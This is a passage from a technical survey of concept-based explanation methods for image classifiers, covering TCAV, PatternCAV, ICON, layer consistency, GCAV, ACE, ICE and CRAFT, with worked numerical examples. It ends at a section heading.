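Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend a similar restriction for confounders, which is to take the images with and without the confounder from the same class. Suppose one neuron responds to melanoma and another to rulers, and 80% of images with a ruler show melanoma, while 20% of images without one do. Over all images, the difference between the mean activations with and without a ruler is (0.6, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the ruler neuron but still has a positive derivative along this vector. Within the melanoma images, the difference is (0, 1) and the derivative is zero. The restriction works only if the images with and without rulers are otherwise alike within the class. Larger lesions, for example, might be photographed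 with a ruler more often.

### Differences of means against classifier normals

Another remedy changes how the vector is fitted. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label t from the activation a. PatternCAV, the "pattern" direction from *Navigating Neural Space*, instead comes from predicting the activation from the label, one neuron at a time:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

When the label is either 0 or 1, this is simply the difference of means.

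The ordinary CAV and PatternCAV differ because a classifier uses every neuron that helps to separate the groups, including neurons that carry no information about the concept. Suppose neuron 1 contains the concept plus noise and neuron 2 contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so the ordinary CAV points along (1, −1). The concept changes only neuron 1, so PatternCAV, which uses the difference of means, points along (1, 0). If the class logit increases with neuron 2 and does not depend on neuron 1, the ordinary CAV gives a negative derivative, while PatternCAV correctly gives zero.

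To test this in trained networks, *Navigating Neural Space* adds known concepts to images, including timestamps on skin lesions and extra brightness in hand X-rays, and records how the activations change. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, PatternCAV was closer to the true direction, while the ordinary CAV separated the images better. The paper therefore notes that ordinary CAVs may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

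PatternCAV also has an advantage for comparing models, because its derivative doesn't depend on how a network scales its neurons. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but in the second, neuron 2's activations are half as large and the next layer's weights on them are twice as large. If the difference of means in the first network is (1, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the derivative along the difference is 1. In the second network, the difference is (1, 0.5) and the gradient is (2, −2), so the derivative is still 1. The normal of an unpenalised logistic regression instead changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the derivative along it goes from 1 to −2, so the TCAV score would change from 1 to 0.

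However, PatternCAV is unaffected by other features only if they are uncorrelated with the concept in the probe images. Suppose one neuron detects red and another detects triangles, each with a noise variance of 0.01. Triangles appear in 90% of the red images and 10% of the others. PatternCAV uses the difference of means, (1, 0.8), which points almost as much towards triangles as towards red. Triangles are present in only some images of each group, which adds 0.09 to the variance of the second neuron. The best linear classifier, which gives the ordinary CAV, divides each difference by its neuron's variance and points along (1, 0.08). For a class with gradient (−0.5, 1), such as "blue triangles", red lowers the logit. The ordinary CAV correctly gives a negative score, but PatternCAV gives a positive one.

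So neither method is better in every case. If red and triangle always occur together, both methods produce (1, 1). *Navigating Neural Space* leaves separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Dividing the variance among all concepts at once

ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026, analyses all the concepts together. In four steps, it measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct class label.

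1. Record the layer's activations for a set of labelled images, and put the concept labels and the class label in a second table. Scale every column of both tables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find one weighted sum of neurons and one weighted sum of labels whose covariance is as large as possible. Subtract what they account for and repeat, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
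3. Within each pair, sort the labels by the size of their weights and add them to a regression one by one. Credit each label only with the variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
4. Add up each label's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. The rest is the unexplained share.

The third step keeps a concept from getting much credit just because it is correlated with a more important one. For example, if triangle alone explains 30% of the variance, red alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 35%, triangle receives 30% and red receives the remaining 5%.

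Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images with 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the picture. They trained 90 networks and compared each method's importance scores with the true shares of variance, using an error measure that runs from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods in each layer. At the logit, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' importance scores grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON. The comparison favours ICON somewhat, because the true values are shares of variance, which probes and CAVs are not designed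 to estimate.

The next test used the ten VGG-16 skin-lesion classifiers that Rane and colleagues trained with the artificial microscope overlay in 0 to 90% of the melanoma images. As the overlay became more common, ICON's score for it at the logits rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts and classes.

They then measured the importance of a timestamp to the network trained with the overlay in 40% of melanoma images. The timestamp was absent from the training images, and its correlation with the overlay in the test images ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance at every correlation, PatternCAV gave it about 9%, and the ordinary CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes would be 5.6%. This was a hard test for CAVs because it used the last two layers, where TCAV is least informative.

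ICON also gave clearer results for brain scans. A network classifying people as binge drinkers or not was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For a network that estimates age, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and left about 22% unexplained. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. A statistical test that controlled for age and the other leading concepts found no significant link between the network's output and either employment status or sex.

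ICON detects only linear relationships, so its unexplained share can reflect either a missing concept or one encoded nonlinearly. In a hidden layer, it measures only encoding, not whether the model uses the concept. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through the layers to the output and checking the result with other tests.

The rule for shared variance can also exaggerate differences between models. Suppose that in model A, red alone explains 30% of the variance, triangle alone explains 29%, and together they explain 31%. ICON gives red 30% and triangle 1%. Now suppose that in model B, red alone explains 29%, triangle alone explains 30%, and together they still explain 31%. ICON gives red 1% and triangle 30%. The two models are almost the same, but their scores for red differ by 29 percentage points.

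### When a gap between models reflects entanglement

Two models can entangle the same pair of concepts to different degrees, so their scores may differ even if they use the concepts in the same way. Suppose models A and B both have one direction for red and a perpendicular one for triangle. In both, the gradient of the class logit is always 2 along the triangle direction. Along the red direction, it varies between images and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Red therefore raises the logit in half of the images and lowers it in the other half, so a clean CAV for "red" would score 0.5 in both models.

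If the fitted CAV for "red" has a cosine of 0.1 with the triangle direction in model A and 0.5 in model B, the expected TCAV scores are 0.58 and 0.88, a difference due entirely to the CAVs.

Using the same probe images for both models doesn't rule this out, because the models may have learned different associations from their training data. A comparison should report the similarities between related CAVs in each model alongside the scores. If these similarities differ between the models, the researcher can refit the CAVs on images that vary one concept while holding the other constant. The researcher can also recolour the triangles and measure the change in each model's logit, which doesn't require CAVs but tests dependence instead of sensitivity.

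## Choosing layers and comparing them across architectures

A TCAV score describes one layer of a network, because moving to another layer changes both the CAV and the gradient. In a ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the "striped" concept raised the logits for tigers and leopards at the next-to-last block. At earlier blocks, the scores did not indicate that either class was sensitive to stripes, although the classifiers used to derive the CAVs were over 96% accurate at every block tested.

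### When two CAVs have the same effect

Let f be the part of the network between an early layer and a later one, so that it turns the early activation a₁ into the later activation a₂. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs v₁ and v₂ layer-consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Adding the early CAV in the early layer then has the same effect as adding the later CAV in the later layer. Assuming f is differentiable, the proof shows that this can happen only rarely.

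1. Since a₂ = f(a₁), the condition says that v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a). The left side is a fixed vector, so the right side must be the same for every activation a.
2. Differentiating both sides gives f′(a + v₁) = f′(a). The derivative of f therefore repeats with every step of v₁.
3. Split this derivative into its average over one step, a constant matrix M, and a remainder that averages to zero. Integrating gives f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, where b is a constant and g repeats with every step of v₁.
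4. Substituting this back gives v₂ = Mv₁. A CAV has a nonzero length, so M can't be zero.

The map between the layers must therefore be linear, except for a term that is periodic along the CAV. A network is unlikely to learn a term with exactly that period, so in practice the map would have to be linear. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, breaks the condition. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits all three.

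TCAV scores can agree under weaker conditions, because they depend only on the signs of derivatives at real images. By the chain rule, the derivative along v₁ in the early layer equals the derivative along Jv₁ in the later one, where J is the matrix of f's derivatives at the image's activation. J varies between images, so one early CAV corresponds to a different later direction for each image. The two scores will be similar if the logit's derivatives along Jv₁ and v₂ usually have the same sign.

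### How often layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of the consistency condition for stripes in ResNet-50, using steps about 1% as long as a typical activation. This error was smaller for ordinary CAVs than for random CAVs or random directions. Optimising v₂, the later layer's vector, to minimise the error reduced it further but not to zero, which suggests that no vector in that layer fully reproduces the early CAV's effect.

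Some scores changed sign between layers. In a network trained on the synthetic Elements images, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, so both layers encode crosses, but this accuracy doesn't show whether crosses influence the class positively or negatively.

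In the melanoma network, the score for "ruler" was above the random baseline at one block of the third stage and below it at the last block. The accuracy of the CAVs at the two blocks differed by less than one percentage point. The scores may conflict simply because each CAV at the last block scores 0 or 1, so the mean there is the share of CAVs that score 1, while the mean at the earlier block also reflects differences between images.

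To find out how common disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues take the share p of layers whose score lies above the random baseline and compute

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. If six of eight layers are on one side, it is 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
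| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If eight layers fell on either side at random, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers usually show the same direction of effect. But for about one in seven of the ImageNet pairs, at least a quarter of the layers show the opposite direction from the rest. The measure also ignores the size of the scores, so two layers with scores of 0.52 and 0.98 count as fully consistent, although that difference could easily change the result of a comparison between models.

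Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers represent different aspects of a concept. They generated images that match the CAV for "car" at successive layers. The images for early layers show box-like shapes, and only those for later layers show recognisable parts of cars. Contradictory scores from two layers may therefore both be correct, because they measure different aspects of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing scores at several layers.

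### Stripes on the left

Flattened convolutional activations keep separate channel values for each position in the image, so a CAV trained on them can represent "stripes on the left" if the stripes in the probe images tend to be there.

To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV into its original grid and compute the length of the channel vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are 1 and 0, so the gradient on the right contributes nothing to the derivative. A single CAV often has uneven norms by chance, but for position-neutral probe images the unevenness disappeared when they averaged over 30 CAVs.

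This property can be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs for stripes in general and for stripes on the left scored high, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ from the random baseline. The network therefore responds differently to stripes depending on where they appear in the image.

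It can also mislead. In the melanoma network, the spatial norms for "dark borders" were highest at the top of the image, so the CAV probably represented borders elsewhere less well. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the probe images, the CAVs became more accurate and more layers had significant scores, but the norms became only slightly more even.

Averaging each channel over all positions before fitting the CAV removes the position-specific weights. For ResNet-50's last block, this reduces the activation from 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers to 2,048. The CAV can then represent position only if some channels already encode it, for example by responding only to stripes on the left.

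At an earlier layer, a step along a CAV trained on spatially averaged activations adds the same vector at every position, so the derivative is the sum of the contributions from all positions. If the left half of the image contributes 2 and the right half −1, the total is 1, which hides the opposite effects. Two models' scores are therefore hard to compare if one comes from flattened activations and the other from averaged ones.

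### Class tokens and patch tokens

With a vision transformer, researchers must also choose which tokens to use and how to combine them. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch with a token. It also has a separate class token, which gathers information from the whole image. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers. A researcher can fit the CAV to the class token, to the average of the patch tokens, or to all the patch tokens flattened into a vector of 150,528 numbers.

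The head determines which tokens can affect the logit after the last block. In the classifiers that *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) studies, the head uses only the class token, so the patch tokens have no effect on the logit at that point. The derivative along any patch-token CAV is therefore zero, and so is its TCAV score, even if the CAV is random. One block earlier, patch tokens can still affect the logit because attention can pass their information to the class token.

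Other vision transformers average the patch tokens and pass the result to a linear head, as *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes. Patch-token CAVs work at the end of these networks, but each one's score is either 0 or 1, as in a ResNet.

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) arranges patch tokens in a grid to draw heat maps. The same arrangement would give spatial norms for a patch-token CAV, although Nicolson and colleagues say that spatial norms can't show the spatial dependence of CAVs in transformers. These norms would be harder to interpret, because attention lets each token carry information from anywhere in the image.

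In a preliminary test, Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on the position-dependent version of Elements. The transformer's scores also differed between left and right, but much less than ResNet-50's. This may be because its logits depend less on position or because its CAVs represent position less well.

### Which layers to compare

A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and a ViT-B has 12, with no built-in correspondence between them. Comparing layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each network, assumes that both networks reach the same stage of processing at that depth.

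*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) gives evidence against this assumption. It compares layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's final third did not resemble any part of the ResNet as closely. Layers halfway through the transformer therefore resemble those in the upper half of the ResNet.

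*Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) finds that when layers are matched by CKA, the correspondence between the two architectures changes with the training data. Two matched layers can also represent a particular concept differently, even if they arrange images similarly overall.

Another option is to use the layer where the concept's probe is most accurate in each model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which studies text transformers, objects that this confuses where a concept is stored with where a probe can best recover it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a layer may only be passing on information from much earlier layers, because residual connections add each block's output to its input. That paper instead selects the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply. ResNets and vision transformers also have residual connections, so the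 same concern applies to them. In Nicolson and colleagues' networks, probe accuracy tended to rise towards the final layers, where TCAV scores also become least informative.

An invented example shows how much the choice of layer matters. The TCAV scores below are for the concept "water" and the class "duck" in model A (a ResNet) and model B (a vision transformer), with the probe's accuracy in brackets.

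| Relative depth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 (78%) | 0.60 (86%) |
| 50% | 0.60 (88%) | 0.85 (95%) |
| 75% | 0.90 (93%) | 0.65 (94%) |
| 90% | 0.80 (96%) | 0.50 (91%) |

Each rule for choosing layers gives a different comparison.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth, 50% | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Equal depth, 75% | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |
| CKA match (A at 50%, B at 25%) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
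| Most accurate probe | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |
| Average over layers | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |

Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe gives a fragile result. Model B's probe is 95% accurate at half depth and 94% accurate at three-quarters depth, a difference of one image in a test set of 100. If two images had been classified differently, the probe at three-quarters depth could have been the more accurate one. Model B's score would then be 0.65, and model A would score higher.

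Averaging over layers, as Yang and Kim did for BAM, avoids choosing a single layer but gives more weight to parts of the network with more layers. ResNet-50's four stages contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, so an average over blocks gives the third stage 38% of the weight. This weighting matters little when all the networks are ResNet-50s, as they were in BAM, but a vision transformer has no such stages, so its average would be weighted differently.

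The last layer before a linear head has an obvious counterpart in many other architectures. Aslam and colleagues recommend using it to represent the last five layers of a network. They measure agreement between two layers as one minus the average absolute difference between their scores. The last layer's agreement with the four layers before it was mostly above 0.75.

For CAVs computed as differences of means, however, agreement on stripes and several animal classes in an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 1.000 at the last block to 0.662 one block earlier and 0.244 three blocks before that. CAVs from support vector machines did better, at 0.932 and 0.443 for the same two earlier blocks. A layer that scored 0.5 for every class would have an agreement of at least 0.5, so 0.244 means that some scores were on opposite sides of 0.5. Even where agreement is high, this choice solves the pairing problem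 only by comparing scores of 0 or 1, which can't show which of two models is more sensitive.

Reporting every layer of both models is the most informative option. In the invented example, there are 16 ways to pair a layer of model A with one of model B. Model A scores higher in eight, model B in six, and two are ties, so the data don't support a general ranking. They do show that the score for water peaks at half depth in model B and at three-quarters depth in model A. If a study needs a single number, the researcher should decide how to obtain it before seeing the scores.

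### Fusing the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the need to choose a layer. Their global concept activation vector uses three stages of training to combine the CAVs from many layers of one network.

1. For each layer, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses that layer's CAVs to a fixed length and reconstructs them. This gives CAVs from layers of different sizes the same format.
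2. Train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together across layers and to separate them from random CAVs.
3. Combine them into one vector using attention. Decode this vector back into each layer and compute its TCAV score there. Training minimises the variance of these scores across layers, while a second term in the loss keeps the decoded vectors close to the original CAVs.

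He et al. tested the method on GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2. In GoogLeNet, the score of "dotted" for the class "zebra" varied less across layers, with its standard deviation falling from 0.218 to 0.019, and its mean fell from 0.463 to 0.373. "Striped" still had the highest mean, at 0.699. In the other two networks, the method didn't separate stripes from a less relevant texture. "Zigzagged" and "striped" both averaged 0.597 for zebras in ResNet50V2, and "zigzagged" was slightly higher in MobileNetV2, at 0.628 against 0.600.

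The low variance is weak evidence that the scores are correct, because the third stage optimises for it directly. A vector that scored 0.5 at every layer would have no variance, whatever the network computes. The second loss term guards against this, but only by keeping the result close to the original CAVs, which may be entangled or depend on position. Forcing the scores to agree would also hide real differences between layers. For example, if early layers represent the edges of stripes and later layers represent striped animals, the class may well be sensitive to one and not the other.

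Fusion can also change which model appears more sensitive. The table gives mean scores across layers before and after fusion.

| Class and concept | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spider web, "cobwebbed" | 0.644 → 0.784 | 0.619 → 0.554 |
| Honeycomb, "stratified" | 0.519 → 0.473 | 0.474 → 0.508 |
| Zebra, "dotted" | 0.470 → 0.479 | 0.484 → 0.408 |

The gap between the networks grows from 0.025 to 0.230 for "cobwebbed", and their order reverses for the other two concepts. He et al. suggest that differences between the networks' mean scores reflect the features each architecture emphasises. But each network has its own autoencoders and fusion model, so the differences could also come from how these were trained.

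He and colleagues also report that heat maps based on the fused vectors fit the stripes, cobwebs and honeycombs more closely. In another test, they altered the probe images for "dotted" to make the concept look important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. The ordinary score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the fused score from 0.37 to 0.53.

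These experiments test whether the scores are stable and whether the heat maps look right, but none used a network whose reliance on the concept was known. Testing fusion on BAM's scene classifiers would address this. If fusion improves the scores, the fused score for "dog" should separate classifiers that lose accuracy without the dog from those that don't better than an ordinary average over layers does.

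## Finding concepts without labels: ACE and CRAFT

TCAV misses a cue such as a hospital tag if nobody thinks to test for it. Concept discovery algorithms instead cut a class's images into pieces, look for patterns that recur in the network's activations for those pieces, and rank the patterns by their importance for the class. In one ImageNet classifier, the most important pattern for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball.

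The drawback is that the algorithm returns an unnamed group of image pieces or an unnamed direction in activation space, so a person has to decide what the examples have in common. The name they choose, such as "jersey", may be broader or narrower than what the network responds to.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) divides these methods into two phases, and ACE and CRAFT differ in both. The extraction phase is a form of dictionary learning, which approximates activations as weighted sums of a few learned directions. The importance phase then estimates how much each direction affects the model's output.

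### ACE: clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and applied it to Inception-V3 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. ACE follows six steps for each class.

1. Take 50 random training images of the class.
2. Divide each image into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture objects, parts and textures.
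3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey and record its activation at one layer.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster and repeats.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard clusters that are too rare.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept images.

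The fifth step discards most of the roughly 7,250 segments that fifty images yield, keeping at most 1,000 in 25 clusters of up to 40. A cluster is common enough to keep if it meets any of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images, its segments come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or it has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

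These rules remove clusters such as a patch of grass that fills many segments of a single photograph. They could also remove a real shortcut, such as a hospital tag that appears in 5% of a class's X-rays. A sample of 50 X-rays from that class would contain two or three tagged images, and the rules would keep a cluster of tags from so few images only if it had more than 100 segments.

### Whether people and the network recognise the clusters

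To test whether the clusters looked coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the odd one out. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

In another experiment, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept about 95% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. People therefore recognised that the segments belonged together more reliably than they agreed on a name for them.

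To check the importance scores, Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 validation images and assigned each segment to its nearest concept. Showing the network only the five most important concepts restored about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five caused it to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of these errors may come from altering the images rather than from the missing concepts, as with Jain and colleagues' blacked-out patches.

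Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. So for some classes the network needs the right textures and parts but not their usual arrangement.

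Police lettering was important for "police van", while asphalt was not. The rankings also reflected associations in the training data. Jerseys were important for "basketball", and 48 of the 50 basketball photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained one.

### Problems with grey padding and hard clusters

Resizing changes a segment's scale and often its proportions. A small patch of feathers may fill the whole input, at a size that was rare in the network's training images. Ghorbani and colleagues note that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that are robust to such changes. The grey surround also adds edges that aren't in the original photograph, and two segments may be grouped together because their outlines are similar. If one network is more sensitive to these artefacts than another, the two networks will produce different clusters even if they respond to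 whole photographs in the same way.

K-means also puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if it shows both water and feathers. Conversely, one concept may be split across several clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with high TCAV scores. They could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them.

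Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, add that nobody can tell how much of the network's computation ACE leaves out, because ACE discards segments and can't turn its clusters back into a prediction. Their method, ICE, uses no segments. It approximates the channel values at each position of a convolutional layer as weighted sums of a few non-negative directions. A researcher can feed these approximations into the rest of the network and compare the predictions with the originals.

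Zhang and colleagues compared this factorisation with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best and k-means worst. They then showed people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples matched that concept.

| Network and images | Factorisation | K-means | PCA |
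|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The difference between factorisation and k-means was significant only for Inception-V3. The case for factorisation is therefore that people understand its concepts at least as well as they understand k-means clusters, and that it preserves more of the network's behaviour.

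### CRAFT: activations as sums of concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses a factorisation, but applies it to crops of images. It starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their correct labels, because the goal is to explain the network's decisions, including its mistakes. It takes rectangular crops, resizes them to the input size and records their activations at one layer. Crops need no grey padding, and many modern networks are trained on crops. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, so each crop gives one vector.

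Let A be the table of activations, with one row for each of n crops and one column for each of p neurons. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates it as the product of two smaller tables,

A ≈ UW

where U has n rows and r columns, W has r rows and p columns, and no entry in either is negative. Each row of W is a concept, a direction in activation space. Each row of U describes one crop, and its entries, the coefficients, specify how much of each concept the crop contains. Fel and colleagues use r = 25 concepts and choose U and W to minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and UW.

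Because NMF allows no negative values, concepts can only add to one another. PCA might represent a duck on grass as "duck on water" minus "water", whereas NMF has to build it from parts that are present. A must also be non-negative. This holds after a ReLU, but a vision transformer's tokens usually include negative values, so CRAFT can't factorise them without some modification.

### A factorisation by hand

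Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three patches from duck photographs produce these activations.

| Patch | Activation |
|---|---|
| 1. Water | (4, 2, 0) |
| 2. Feathers | (0, 1, 3) |
| 3. Feathers against water | (2, 2, 3) |

Patch 3 equals half of patch 1 plus all of patch 2, so two concepts are enough. One choice is w₁ = (2, 1, 0) for water and w₂ = (0, 1, 3) for feathers. To find the coefficients for patch 3, solve

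u₁(2, 1, 0) + u₂(0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3)

The first neuron gives 2u₁ = 2 and the third gives 3u₂ = 3, so both coefficients are 1. The second neuron agrees, since 1 + 1 = 2. Patch 1 is 2w₁ and patch 2 is w₂. The complete factorisation is

| | Water | Feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 3 | 1 | 1 |

with the two concepts as the rows of W. Real activations don't fit exactly, so the algorithm alternates, holding W fixed while it improves U and then holding U fixed while it improves W. To analyse a new image, it keeps W and solves only for that image's coefficients.

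K-means with two clusters instead puts patch 3 in the feather cluster, because it is closer to patch 2 (distance √5 ≈ 2.2) than to patch 1 (√13 ≈ 3.6). The description then omits the water in patch 3. K-means is also a factorisation, but one in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Coefficients have no natural unit, because doubling w₁ and halving all the water coefficients leaves UW unchanged. A water coefficient of 2 in one model and 1 in another therefore doesn't mean that the first model's activations contain more water. The concepts may not be unique either. If every patch contained water and feathers in proportions between 1:2 and 2:1, the mixed concepts (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6) would fit the activations just as well as the pure ones. Patches 1 and 2 rule this out in the example because each contains only one concept.

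### Splitting a mixed concept at an earlier layer

Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to the same class, because the head only has to separate classes. A concept found there may mix things that people would keep apart. When this happens, Fel and colleagues select the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept and factorise their activations from an earlier layer. The new concepts are parts of the old one, and the researcher can split them further in the same way.

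This makes the choice of layer matter less than in ACE, but the researcher still decides where to start, which concepts look mixed and when to stop. Two people could produce different hierarchies for the same network, and a researcher comparing two networks may split one network's concepts further because they seem more confusing.

Fel and colleagues tested the splits on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept.

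| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |

Guessing would give 20%. The improvement was significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). In a second task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is expected even if the split is unhelpful, because a crop usually resembles a narrow group of similar crops more than a broad one.

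### Importance as a share of the output's variance

CRAFT measures importance by turning concepts down at random and recording how much the output varies. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and passes it through the rest of the network h. The output is

Y = h((U ⊙ M)W)

where ⊙ means that each concept's coefficient is multiplied by its own random number. The total Sobol index of concept i is

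Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the random numbers except Mᵢ. The numerator is the variance that remains when only concept i changes, averaged over the settings of the others. An index near 0 means that the concept hardly affects the output, and the total index also counts effects that the concept has only in combination with others.

Suppose the head is linear, with weights (0.5, 0, 1) for "duck". In patch 3, the water concept adds 1 to the logit and the feathers concept adds 3, so Y = M₁ + 3M₂. The variances are in the ratio 1² to 3², which gives a Sobol index of 0.1 for water and 0.9 for feathers. Both concepts have a TCAV score of 1, so only the Sobol index shows that feathers contribute more.

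The Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. If the head weights were (−0.5, 0, 1), water would lower the logit by 1 and its index would still be 0.1, but its TCAV score would be 0. The index is also relative to the total variance, so multiplying all of a model's logits by ten doesn't change it. If "water" has an index of 0.3 in two models, it accounts for the same share of the variation in each, but it may change the logit by very different amounts.

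Fel and colleagues compared the two measures on 100,000 ImageNet images by removing concepts from the activations, or adding them, in order of importance. When they ranked concepts by Sobol index rather than TCAV score, the logit fell faster during removal and recovered faster during addition. The test measures how well a ranking orders concepts by the size of their effect, which favours the Sobol index.

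### Showing where a concept is

Drawing a heat map of where a concept appears in a photograph requires knowing how fast the concept's coefficient changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, this combines how fast the activation changes with the pixel and how fast the coefficient changes with the activation. The first rate is easy to compute, but the second is harder because the coefficient comes from an optimisation procedure and generally has no simple formula.

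Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which works from the conditions that the best solution must satisfy. For patch 3, with W fixed, the remaining error must be perpendicular to both concepts. For an activation (a₁, a₂, a₃) this requires

5u₁ + u₂ = 2a₁ + a₂
u₁ + 10u₂ = a₂ + 3a₃

Solving for the water coefficient gives u₁ = (20a₁ + 9a₂ − 3a₃)/49. It rises by about 0.41 for each unit of the first neuron and falls by about 0.06 for each unit of the third. With 25 concepts and no negative coefficients allowed, no single formula applies everywhere, but differentiating the conditions that the best-fitting coefficients satisfy still gives these rates. Standard saliency methods such as GradCAM can then use the rates to draw a map for each concept.

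The maps can help explain a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt, located on the ground, and ski trousers, on the astronaut's legs. Both are common in photographs of people using shovels.

### Whether CRAFT helps people predict a model

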